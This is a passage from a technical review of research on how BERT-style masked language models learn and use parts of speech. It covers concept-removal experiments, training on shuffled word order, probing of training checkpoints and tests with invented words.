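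No one seems to have repeated the layer-by-layer test at masked positions with LEACE or mean projection. Until someone does, the peak around layer 3 could be partly or entirely a side effect of INLP. The new test should remove category information only at the masked position in one version and only at the neighbouring words in another. It should also measure how much of the damage to word prediction comes from changes in what the later layers compute. Each layer adds to the existing representation, so a direction removed at layer 3 might also be missing from the final representation. The early test would then have the same weakness as the last-layer one.

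Belrose and colleagues also removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several next-word models, so that later layers couldn't restore it. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is the loss from guessing words by their frequency alone.

| Model | Intact | Random removal | Part of speech removed | Word frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
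| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

They conclude that these models rely heavily on part-of-speech information. The LLaMA results support this well, but the largest Pythia model did worse than it would have by ignoring the context. Losing part-of-speech information can't explain that by itself, since the model would still have everything else in the text. The removal probably made the later layers malfunction, and some of the damage in the other models could have the same cause. The size of the effect also depends on how the category is removed. An older method did even more harm, raising the loss of LLaMA 7B to 3.24.

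### Properties that correlate with the category

Even a precise method can remove more than the category, because a classifier can use any feature that helps predict the category. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen under seemingly ideal conditions. They assumed that a representation has separate features for a concept and for the model's main task, and that the concept features alone are enough to identify the concept perfectly. If the task features also correlate with the concept for the examples nearest the boundary, a classifier can widen its margin by using them too, and INLP then damages those task features.

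As a result, removing a concept can lower a model's accuracy even if the model never used that concept. Kumar and colleagues confirmed this with classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, and they name amnesic probing as one of the affected methods.

The problem is especially severe for word prediction, because the category depends so strongly on the word. A classifier can find most determiners by recognising "the" and "a", so removing the directions it uses also removes information about those two words. Frequency probably adds to the problem. Function words are much more common than content words, so a direction that reflects frequency would also help to tell them apart. LEACE and mean projection don't solve this, because they make the average representations of all categories equal, whatever caused the averages to differ.

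In an appendix to *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to Hewitt and Liang's random word tags, although they didn't consider this a suitable control. Removing these tags damaged predictions at masked positions more than removing random directions did, but less than removing real categories did. So the real categories matter more to the predictions than arbitrary groups of words do. This counts against the crudest by-product explanation, but not against the version with similar output columns.

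### What linear removal leaves behind

Linear removal can also leave traces of a category behind. In the experiments on gender in word vectors, a linear classifier could no longer find the gender after INLP, but a small neural network still identified it correctly 85.0% of the time. After mean projection, the network was right 81.6% of the time. BERT's layers aren't linear, so they could in principle use such traces. An unchanged word prediction score after removal therefore doesn't prove that BERT never uses the category.

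Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how complete the removal is at masked positions. They tried to remove the subject's number from sentences like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", then used a separately trained probe to test how much of that information was left. The score is 1 if the probe gives singular and plural equal probability, and 0 if it still gives one of them all the probability. In the last layer, INLP scored only 0.33, and RLACE, another linear method, scored 0.30.

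These low scores may be partly due to the probe rather than the methods. Canby and colleagues point out that every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so their probe had not been trained on representations without one and may have evaluated them inaccurately.

Their more successful methods replaced one value with the other, for example singular with plural. One of these used the same classifiers as INLP but moved each representation to the opposite side of the boundary. In the last layer it scored the maximum of 1.0 for completeness, and at most settings it made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time. It was the most reliable method in layers 10 to 12, but non-linear replacement was more reliable in layers 1 to 9. This is another reason to be careful with INLP's results for the early layers.

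*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, explains that removing information tests what happens when a model loses it, while replacing a representation with one from another input tests whether the information is sufficient to produce a behaviour. A researcher could take the part of an early representation that marks a gap as a noun and transplant it into a gap that hides a verb. If BERT then predicted nouns that suited the new sentence, and the later layers strengthened the change instead of just passing it on, the category would be much harder to dismiss as a by-product.

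## Training on text with scrambled word order

Removing a category from a trained network tests whether the network uses it, but doesn't show which regularities in the text the network learned it from. To find out, researchers can remove a regularity, most obviously word order, from the training text and train a new network on the result. If a network trained on scrambled sentences still separates nouns from verbs, it must be able to learn the difference from which words occur together.

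### The distributional hypothesis

The distributional hypothesis, which goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris in the 1950s, holds that words with similar contexts have similar meanings. "Dog" and "cat" both occur in sentences about vets, for example, so a program can detect their similarity just by counting the words that appear near them. The result depends heavily on whether the counts include word order. The counts below are invented and assume 100 sentences for each word.

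| Word | Sentences with "vet" | Sentences with "proof" | Times directly after "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| cat | 18 | 0 | 45 |
| barked | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| theorem | 0 | 25 | 55 |

Cosine similarity compares two rows and is 1 if their numbers are in the same proportions. "Dog" and "cat" score 1 whichever columns we use. With only the first two columns, which ignore word order, "dog" also scores 1 with "barked" but 0 with "theorem", so the words group by topic rather than part of speech. When we include the third column, "dog" scores 0.85 with "theorem" and 0.37 with "barked".

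Scrambling word order should therefore weaken part-of-speech categories the most. It should affect named entity types less, because people's names appear in sentences with "born" and "married", and city names with "mayor" and "airport". The effect on semantic tags should fall in between. "Green" has the same colour tag as a noun and as an adjective, so the other words in the sentence may be enough to identify it. But "no" and "every" both occur in sentences on any topic, so the other words may help less in identifying their tags.

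### Shuffled words, shuffled pairs and random text

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained versions of RoBERTa on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. For one version, they shuffled each sentence so that no word kept its position. "Marie Curie cut the ribbon in Paris" might become "ribbon Paris Marie in the Curie cut". For three others, they shuffled groups of two, three or four neighbouring words. With groups of two, the same sentence might become "in Paris the ribbon Marie Curie cut".

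They also trained two control models. One learned from words drawn at random according to their frequency, so the words in a "sentence" were unrelated (although multi-word names stayed whole). The other learned from natural text but had no position vectors, so it couldn't detect word order.

Sinha and colleagues then trained every model further on ordinary sentences for a range of language tasks. On average, the model trained on shuffled words scored only 3.3 points below the one trained on natural text, while the random-text control scored 18 points below. Even on PAWS, where the task is to judge whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing, the word-shuffled model scored 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for the natural-text model and 58.6% for the random-text control. They conclude that co-occurrence largely explains the success of masked training.

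But the further training taught the models some word order. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the sentences at that stage too, the word-shuffled model's PAWS score fell to 73.3%. Tests without further training give better evidence of what the models learned from masked prediction.

### Parts of speech and verb agreement

These are the results of three such tests, in per cent. The probes for parts of speech and for dependency links (which word attaches to which) are linear.

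| Training text | Part of speech, Penn Treebank | Part of speech, web text | Dependency links, Penn Treebank | Verb agreement at a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 93.1 | 88.8 | 66.5 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled groups of four | 92.1 | 87.2 | 66.5 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled pairs | 91.8 | 87.6 | 64.7 | 61.3 |
| Shuffled words | 87.8 | 80.8 | 57.2 | 59.0 |
| Random text | 84.2 | 79.8 | 57.3 | 65.4 |

A probe on the random-text model got 84.2% of Penn tags right, although the model was never trained on a real sentence. The tagged words were visible, so the probe could learn which tag each word usually takes. On dependency links, the word-shuffled model did no better than the random-text control.

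The agreement test is the only one of the three at masked positions. In a sentence such as "the keys to the cabinet [MASK] on the table", the model had to prefer "are" to "is". Singular and plural present-tense verbs have different Penn tags, so this is a fine distinction between word categories, and guessing would score 50%. Shuffling even groups of four words cost 24 points. (The random-text model's 65.4% means little, since it gave both verb forms almost no probability.)

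Other tag-like information survived shuffling almost completely. A probe on the representation of a whole sentence identified the tense of its main verb 87.8% of the time after natural training, 87.9% after training on shuffled words and 68.5% after training on random text. Word order adds little here because the verb's form shows its tense, and other words such as "yesterday" often do too. For detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the scores were 81.8%, 58.4% and 57.4%, respectively.

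### Order that leaks into shuffled text

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied that the shuffled text still contained information about order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer cut them into pieces, so the pieces of a rare word stayed next to each other in the right order. A network could learn from them that adjacent positions matter. Some original word pairs also survived by chance, especially in short sentences. Even shuffling the pieces left a little information about order, because sentence length is related to both word choice and position.

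The first leak matters especially for word categories, because endings such as "-ed" are among the best clues to part of speech. If the tokenizer splits off an ending, the network can still learn which stems come before it.

The shuffling may also have left a consistent, though strange, word order in the text. Sinha and colleagues used the same random seed for every sentence, which would rearrange all ten-word sentences, for example, in the same way. They trained another model with several seeds and found similar scores on most tasks, but they didn't report its part-of-speech accuracy. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), a commentary on experiments with next-word models, reports that a fixed shuffle for each sentence length was hard to learn, but that truly random shuffles were harder.

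To show that the models had retained word order, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a classifier to judge which of two words came first in a normal sentence. It was right 80% of the time with the natural model, 72% with the word-shuffled one and 50% with the one that had no position vectors. But the models with position vectors receive each word's position as input, so the result may show only that they preserve it, not that they have learned usual English word order. Stronger evidence of the leak is that the word-shuffled model's attention favoured adjacent words from the first layer.

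They also found tasks on which shuffled training hurt performance more, even after further training on normal sentences. One task is to decide who "he" refers to in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Both names appear with the same words, so only word order shows who did the explaining. Accuracy on such sentences fell from 73.5% to 62.9%. Across six tasks that depend more on context, the average drop was 8.1 points, compared with 1.75 on two others.

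### Working out what a sentence lacks

A network can sometimes infer a masked word's category without word order. The words "ribbon", "the", "Curie" and "Marie" lack a verb, so if one word is missing, it is probably a verb. This works much less well when several words are masked. Suppose every sentence consists of "the", a noun and a verb, and both the noun and the verb are masked. Without word order, each gap is equally likely to be either, and this uncertainty, which word order would remove, adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the loss at each gap. A network without position vectors would compute identical representations for the two gaps, so no hyperplane could separate them by category.

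Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) confirmed this in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, using an artificial language for which they could estimate the true probabilities with and without word order. With one masked word, the two probabilities were close, and a BERT without position vectors did about as well as a normal one. The gap grew with each additional mask. In real text, BERT's 15% masking hides about four tokens in a sentence of 25, and ModernBERT's 30% hides seven or eight, so learning word order would improve both models' predictions.

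Masked models trained on natural text come to depend on word order. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) scrambled the input of two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, and their accuracy on masked words fell close to zero in every language tested. Some of that drop must have occurred because the input was unfamiliar, since neither model had trained on scrambled text.

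### From co-occurrence to grammatical links

In *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, Zhang and Hashimoto (2021) explain how masked prediction can distinguish words connected by grammar from words that share a topic. For example, "vet" and "barked" occur together only because both relate to dogs. If the rest of the sentence already reveals that topic, "vet" doesn't help predict "barked" by suggesting dogs, and only a more direct dependency between the two words would help.

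They express this with conditional mutual information, the amount that one word reveals about another when the rest of the sentence is known. Write $x_i$ and $x_j$ for the two words, $R$ for the rest of the sentence and $Z$ for the topic. Then

$$I(x_i; x_j \mid R) - I(x_i; x_j \mid Z, R) \le 2H(Z \mid R)$$

where $H(Z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the topic that remains after reading $R$. If $R$ settles the topic, the right-hand side is zero and the topic can't inflate the measured dependency. Zhang and Hashimoto also prove that a model with a low masked loss must estimate this quantity well.

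Masked training evidently teaches a model something useful even when the gaps don't resemble the task it is later used for. An older explanation was that the training helps because some gaps happen to give practice at such tasks. For example, filling the gap in "I [MASK] this movie" with "like" or "hate" is practice in judging reviews. Zhang and Hashimoto tested this explanation by training BERT further with only such gaps, with none of them, or with random masking. On three classification tasks, random masking gave results much closer to training with none of these gaps than to training with only these gaps, and even training with none of them improved on the original BERT.

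To test whether that something is grammar, they linked the words with the highest conditional mutual information in each sentence and compared the links with a dependency tree. In sentences of up to ten words, 58.7% of the links were right, compared with 54.1% when each word was linked to the next and 28.5% for random trees. Links based on plain co-occurrence, which ignores the rest of the sentence, were right 33.9% of the time. The advantage over linking neighbours was largest for words that are often apart, such as a verb and its object (59.0% against 30.3%).

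Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, got a less favourable result with a simpler measure, which compares how probable BERT finds a word with and without one other word visible:

$$\log \frac{p(w_i \mid \text{all other words})}{p(w_i \mid \text{all other words except } w_j)}$$

If hiding "ribbon" reduced the probability of "cut" from 0.27 to 0.03, the score would be $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. On sentences of all lengths, BERT-base's links were right 46% of the time, slightly less often than links between neighbouring words (49%). Replacing the probability of the word with the probability of its part of speech raised BERT's accuracy only to 48%. BERT's statistical dependencies therefore overlap with grammatical ones but differ from them substantially, even when computed from categories instead of words.

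### Verbs need order more than nouns do

Parts of speech differ in how much they depend on word order. Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, trained small RoBERTa models on about 10 million words of speech to children. They scrambled one copy of the text with Sinha and colleagues' program. In another copy, they kept the word order but replaced the content words around each verb with random words of the same part of speech, so "you can eat your supper when it's cooked" became "you can eat your one when it's built".

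Training on scrambled text hurt the models' ability to fill in masked verbs in normal sentences more than training on text in which the words accompanying verbs had been replaced. For nouns, scrambling did less damage than replacing the words accompanying nouns. Keeping noun phrases together during the shuffle helped with nouns but not with verbs. The reversal between verbs and nouns rules out the possibility that scrambling simply destroys more information. But the test counted only exact words, so it can't show whether a model that missed a verb predicted some other verb.

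Two studies trace finer distinctions of meaning to co-occurrence. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives the arrangement of words such as months and place names from how often they occur near each other. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives a similar derivation for broader and narrower concepts, using counts that ignore which word comes first. These results support the prediction that much of what semantic tags and entity types capture can be learned without word order. But the second study counted only nouns, so it doesn't show how nouns separate from verbs.

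*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the word-shuffled model with a probe that rebuilds dependency trees from distances between representations. The probe recovered 81.5% of links from BERT-base but only 9.3% from the shuffled model, and the paper concludes that nothing of the tree survives. The 9.3% is no better than chance, since a random tree over $n$ words contains on average a share $2/n$ of the correct links, which is 8% to 10% for sentences of 20 to 25 words. That seems too low, because word positions are readable in this model, and a probe that used them to link neighbouring words would get about half the links right. The result may reflect how well this probe works on the shuffled model more than what the model learned.

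### How much is left for order

The random-text control allows a rough estimate of how much of the gain in part-of-speech accuracy remains after shuffling. On the Penn Treebank, natural training adds about nine points to the accuracy a probe can reach from the words alone. Training on shuffled words keeps about 40% of that gain, and training on shuffled pairs keeps about 85%. On web text, shuffled words keep only about 10%, but shuffled pairs again keep about 85%. The estimate for pairs is steadier than the one for shuffled words, which is very uncertain because accuracy on web text varied by more than three points between training runs. The leaks probably also inflate the estimate for shuffled words.

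Co-occurrence within a sentence accounts for less than half of what a model learns about parts of speech from context. Most of the rest seems to come from immediate neighbours, such as "the" before a noun. The model needs very little grammar to learn these broad categories, but it needs word order over longer stretches of text to make finer distinctions between verb forms at masked positions.

No one has yet tested the prediction that named entities and semantic tags survive scrambling better. The closest evidence comes from *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024), in which shuffling changed the same models' scores on word analogies only slightly. Sinha and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could measure manifold capacity at masked positions in each layer, for all three kinds of category, without training new models.

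## When categories appear during training

Almost all the experiments so far examined networks that had finished training. Researchers can also probe checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at intervals during training. If BERT uses a word's category to predict the word, category information should appear before it gets good at choosing words, or at the same time.

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) followed BERT-base through two million training steps, where a step is one update of the network's weights. They used the MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT models that differ in their random starting weights. The first public checkpoint after the start is at step 20,000, when probes could already recover most of the information they would ever recover, so the team trained the early steps again and saved 29 checkpoints of its own. With five sets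 of starting weights, they had 290 networks in total. They probed each one for nine kinds of information, including parts of speech, named entities and semantic tags, always at visible words.

### Comparing probes from different checkpoints

A probe's score can be high before the network has learned anything. On the untrained networks, probes for parts of speech already reached an F1 above 60%, probably because every word has a fixed random vector that a probe can memorise. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore also measured codelength, the number of bits it takes to record the correct labels with the probe's help:

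$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[\sum_{x,y} \log_2 p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \gamma)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels $y$ given the probe's predictions. The second is the number of bits needed to describe the probe $\theta$ itself, where $\beta$ is the distribution of probe weights after training and $\gamma$ is a prior that favours weights near zero. Suppose two probes both give the right tag a probability of 0.9 for each of 10,000 words, so that encoding the labels takes about 1,500 bits. If one probe takes 6,000 bits to describe and the other takes 1,500, their codelengths are 7,500 and 3,000 bits. The shorter codelength means that the second probe uses a simpler pattern to predict the tags equally well.

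They also checked whether the category stays in the same place. A probe for $c$ categories has $c$ columns of 768 numbers, and these columns span a subspace, the set of directions in which the probe reads the category. Write $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ for matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspaces of two probes. The angles between the subspaces are

$$\phi_i = \arccos \sigma_i(Q_A^\top Q_B)$$

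where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. An angle of 0° means a shared direction, and 90° means that the two have nothing in common. If a probe with one column reads the direction (1, 0) at one checkpoint and (1, 1) at the next, the angle is 45°.

Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the subspaces turned by about 45° from each checkpoint to the next. By the end of training they turned by only 5° to 20°, even though the late checkpoints are much further apart. The codelength for parts of speech kept falling after the probe's F1 had levelled off, so the network was still reorganising this information.

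Networks with different starting weights had subspaces more than 80° apart at the same step. They may still represent parts of speech in the same way, because two networks could arrange nouns and verbs identically but along different axes, and the angles would still be large.

### Parts of speech settle early, names keep improving

Scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Part-of-speech F1 passed 90% of its final value by about step 10,000, or 0.5% of the full training. Semantic tags followed a similar course with more variation. Dependency relations took until about step 100,000, and named entity scores were still improving after that.

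Within each labelling system, scores levelled off first for the classes with few members. Scores for determiners and pronouns changed little after step 10,000, while those for nouns kept improving. Among named entities, scores for times and numbers levelled off early, but those for people and organisations kept rising. Every common determiner can appear in the first few batches, whereas new names keep appearing throughout training.

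In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared a wider range of abilities in RoBERTa, using 62 checkpoints across one million training steps. On linear probes for parts of speech, named entities and grammatical links, the model made 97% of its total improvement in the first 200,000 steps. On most tests of facts and common sense, it needed more than 500,000 steps to reach 97% of its best score. In one such test, the model has to fill in the missing word in "You can use [MASK] to bathe your dog".

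RoBERTa showed no learning on many of the reasoning tests. It did no better than chance at comparing the sizes of objects. When it had to choose between words like "never" and "always" in "A chicken [MASK] has horns", it scored best before any training. The model still learned linguistic knowledge before facts when Liu and colleagues trained it on only Wikipedia, only news or only stories.

Step counts from different studies aren't directly comparable because a step can cover very different amounts of text. Ten thousand steps covered 133 million tokens in the study by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues and about ten times as many in the RoBERTa study.

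In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) applied the *Subspace Chronicles* probes to 50 training runs of Pythia, using next-word models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Scores again began to rise around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off around step 10,000. Each Pythia step covers about two million tokens, so by step 10,000 these models had processed about 21 billion tokens, more than 150 times as many as the BERT models. The early rise therefore also occurs in next-word training, and it seems to depend more on the number of updates than on the amount of text.

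The training schedule may also affect the timing. In the BERT runs, the size of each update grew over the first 10,000 steps and then shrank, so the steep phase ended when the updates were largest. A run with a different schedule would show how much of the timing is due to the schedule.

### The layers specialise late

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also tracked each task's centre of gravity, the average layer weighted by the probe's mixing weights. Between steps 100 and 1,000, it moved into the lower half of the network for every task. It then climbed until about step 10,000, while the tasks still shared much the same layers. The tasks separated gradually, up to about step 500,000. Parts of speech and other grammatical tasks settled towards the middle, topic moved down, and sentiment and inference between sentences moved up.

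The order of tasks across layers that some researchers see in BERT therefore develops late in training. Probes could identify parts of speech accurately hundreds of thousands of steps before this order was complete, so a network doesn't need it to represent them.

The subspaces for parts of speech and dependency relations were close to each other, and those for named entities overlapped with those for parts of speech and semantic tags. These overlaps were greatest between training steps 10,000 and 100,000, then weakened.

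### Function words before nouns at masked positions

In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) tested when ALBERT learns to predict masked words of each part of speech, which probes at visible words can't show. Every 5,000 training steps, they masked words of each part of speech and counted how many the network predicted exactly. They divided each score by its value after one million steps. Function words such as determiners and prepositions approached their final accuracy first, followed by verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and proper nouns, in roughly that order. BERT also learned function words before content words, and learned both faster than ALBERT.

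Part of this order comes from frequency. The model learned the 50th to 99th most common tokens before rarer ones, but Chiang and colleagues saw no clear difference between tokens ranked around 300 and those ranked around 1,550, so they conclude that part of speech matters too. *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) shows the same effect of frequency in small masked models whose training masks a token more often if the model predicts it badly. Early in training, the masking rate fell quickly for common tokens and rose for rare ones.

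Exact accuracy is a poor measure of when the category becomes available, because knowing the category nearly identifies a determiner but not a noun. A better measure would split the masked loss at each checkpoint, as in the earlier Curie example, into the loss from predicting the category and the loss from predicting the word within it. If categories come first, the category loss should fall while the word loss is still high. No one seems to have plotted this for a masked model trained on ordinary text, but two recent studies offer related evidence. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained transformers on an artificial language with four word classes. Early in training, the models assigned probability to unseen sequences in a way that treated the broadest classes as uniform. The pattern held when the classes came in a different order.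 In *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026), GPT-2 separated whole classes of verbs early, and its predictions for individual verbs developed gradually afterwards.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes what looks like the opposite order in Pythia. After one to four billion tokens, the features that most affected the model's choices on grammar tests responded to specific tokens or irregular forms such as "woman". Later, more abstract grammatical features had the most effect. But Pythia reaches four billion tokens at about step 1,900, when probes for word categories had barely begun to improve. Both accounts could be right if the model learns a few common words first, then broad classes, then the many rarer words within each class.

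### Attention that follows syntactic links

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues changed what a masked model could learn during training in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They studied syntactic relations between words, such as the link between a verb and its object, rather than word categories. Their experiment is still relevant because it shows what intervening in training can establish that a series of probes can't.

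In a trained BERT, some attention heads (the parallel attention operations in each layer) specialise in one kind of link between words. In "builds ugly nests", one head might connect "nests" with "ugly" and another might connect it with "builds". For each kind of link, Chen and colleagues picked the head that found it most reliably, then counted how many words these heads connected to the right partner. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test on which guessing scores 50%. The model should prefer, for example, "These casseroles disgust Kayla" to the same sentence with "disgusts".

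To locate sudden changes in a score $f$, they looked for the step $t$ with the sharpest upward bend:

$$\text{break}(f, \Delta) = \arg\max_t \big( [f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)] \big)$$

In all three BERT-base runs, the masked-word prediction loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Syntactic attention jumped as the drop began and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy jumped shortly afterwards, while the loss was still falling.

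To test whether the first jump enabled the second, they added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{masked}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$D(x_i)$ contains the words that depend on $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention that any head places between $x_i$ and one of these words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs.

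| Syntactic attention | Loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Permanently suppressing syntactic attention removed both jumps and left the network worse at grammar, which slower learning doesn't fully explain. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed network predicted masked words as well as the normal network had after 100,000, but it scored 62% on BLiMP, compared with the normal network's 74%. The network with extra syntactic attention matched the normal one on BLiMP despite a far higher loss. With three runs and standard errors of up to five points, the BLiMP differences are less certain than the differences in loss, but they suggest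 that syntactic attention matters for grammar in particular.

Brief suppression helped slightly. When suppression ended after 3,000 steps, networks developed syntactic attention sooner and more strongly, and had a lower loss at step 100,000, though the advantage was gone by step 300,000. If suppression lasted well beyond about 6,000 steps, the jump in syntactic attention never occurred. Around that point, the suppressed networks began to lower the loss in another way, which Chen and colleagues think relies on words from a wider stretch of text, largely regardless of their distance. Networks did worst when suppression ended in the middle of this change.

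That alternative resembles what a model can learn from shuffled sentences, so the suppressed networks would probably separate parts of speech less well at masked positions. Chen and colleagues didn't measure this. Some BLiMP items depend on fine categories, such as the distinction between "broke" and "broken", but a model that chooses the wrong form could just as easily have failed to link related words in the sentence as lack the category.

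The penalty may also have made it harder for the model to use neighbouring words in general, because many syntactic links in English join neighbours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could affect some related factor. A useful control would penalise attention between words that are equally close but not syntactically linked.

Other work supports the idea that attention patterns determine when the loss suddenly drops. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a BERT model to fill in missing numbers in a grid. Its loss stayed flat, then fell suddenly as its attention heads developed patterns suited to the task. In the tiny next-word models of *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), attention gradually improved before the drop, while the loss was still flat. Pushing attention towards or away from the best pattern changed how long the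 loss stayed flat.

### Checkpoints of newer models

Most checkpoint studies from 2025 and 2026 use next-word models, largely because Pythia has 154 public checkpoints per run. In Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, Li and Subramani found that the dictionary form of a visible word became harder to read as training went on, while inflection stayed readable in Pythia. Word identity thus faded more than grammatical category during training, much as it does in deeper layers.

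Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT learn by predicting masked stretches of speech. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) reports that in these models, different levels of linguistic structure had different learning curves, and most probe scores stopped rising before step 100,000.

For text, *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) trained two versions of ModernBERT on a trillion tokens each and saved checkpoints. It used them to compare how efficiently different designs learn and did not look for categories. Before testing each checkpoint, it trained a copy on 50 billion more tokens while reducing the size of the updates to zero. This precaution is sensible because *EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints of next-word models from the middle of a long run did worse than models that had completed a full run on the same amount of text. Category scores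 from checkpoints without this extra training may also be too low, which would make categories seem to appear later than they do.

### What the timing can show

In the BERT runs of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, the masked loss began to fall after about 100 steps, while the probe scores began to rise only after about 1,000. The early fall probably has little to do with context, so it is weak evidence against the idea that categories help to predict words. A network that gives all 30,000 tokens the same probability has a loss of $\ln 30{,}000 \approx 10.3$, and it can reduce this a lot by learning which words are common. Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models learned word frequencies first. The later fall in loss, as the network learns to use context, is the part relevant to categories.

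According to *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026), Pythia-410M's sensitivity to changes in sentence structure rose abruptly at one stage of training, and the rise didn't closely follow the model's general ability to predict text.

A probe can also find information in a model before the model uses it, or even before any training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that a probe on Pythia-6.9B could identify the verb form that agreed with the subject before the model's own predictions favoured it. On another task, which was to work out which of two people a sentence should name next, the probe was already right 92.8% of the time on the untrained model. An early probe score therefore needs to be compared with an untrained baseline to show what the model learned in training.

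Even if BERT clearly learned categories before words, that wouldn't settle whether it uses the categories. Every masked noun gives the network practice at telling nouns from verbs, but only a masked "ribbon" gives it direct practice at predicting "ribbon". This difference in practice is enough that broad distinctions should come first, much as the networks trained on artificial trees learned the lowest level first. The by-product explanation predicts the same order, since the output vectors of nouns could move away from those of verbs before they move away from each other.

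Chen and colleagues found no correlation between syntactic attention and either masked loss or BLiMP accuracy across the 25 MultiBERTs, yet suppressing that attention had a large effect. The finished networks may differ too little from one another for a correlation to show.

To test word categories in the same way, researchers would penalise a network during training whenever a probe could read the category at a masked position in a middle layer. If the network still reached an equally low loss, categories wouldn't be a necessary step. A higher loss would be evidence that they are necessary, but only if the penalty had left information about individual words intact. Removing a concept from a finished network raises the same difficulty.

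## Does the model treat a new word as a member of a category?

Nearly all the evidence on BERT so far comes from words that appeared often in its training text. A probe may identify "ribbon" as a noun because of what the network has stored about that particular word, and removing a category can also remove information about the words in it. An invented word avoids this problem because the network has stored nothing about it. Someone who hears "I saw a blick" knows that "The blick jumped" is also possible English.

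Stored knowledge can greatly affect test scores. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) examined tests of whether models can handle new combinations of familiar parts. Pretrained models' scores dropped drastically when words they had never seen replaced the familiar ones, but the scores of networks without pretraining did not. Some of the drop may come from the new words' untrained vectors rather than from poor generalisation.

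### From infants to BERT

The new-word test comes from research on children. Höhle, Weissenborn and colleagues (2004), in *Functional elements in infants' speech processing*, familiarised German infants with an invented word, then used head turns to measure their interest in new sentences where it was a noun or a verb. Infants of 14 to 16 months could use a preceding determiner to class the word as a noun, but those of 12 to 13 months couldn't. A preceding subject pronoun didn't help infants class the word as a verb.

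Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, adapted this test for BERT-large. They gave it one sentence for each of two new words, which we can call "blick" and "dax":

- "A blick needs two people" (noun)
- "She dax at the group" (verb)

The sentences are the same length and have the new word in the same place. The test then masked a word in other sentences, such as "Keep everyone else company by sitting in the [MASK]" and "The colonel [MASK] us to a hotel". BERT had to give "blick" a higher probability than "dax" in the first sentence and a lower one in the second. Guessing would score 50%.

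BERT's vocabulary includes about 1,000 unused tokens, whose vectors have kept their random starting values. Kim and Smolensky used two of these tokens as the new words and trained only those two vectors, freezing the rest of the network. They trained for 70 passes through the two sentences and kept the version that did best on a separate set of test sentences. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for all six pairs of categories.

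| Categories | Overall | Gaps for the first category | Gaps for the second category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, verb | 88.1 | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| Verb, adjective | 87.3 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Noun, adjective | 83.1 | 86.2 | 80.0 |
| Verb, adverb | 78.7 | 80.2 | 77.2 |
| Adjective, adverb | 71.2 | 60.6 | 81.8 |
| Noun, adverb | 67.3 | 63.0 | 71.6 |

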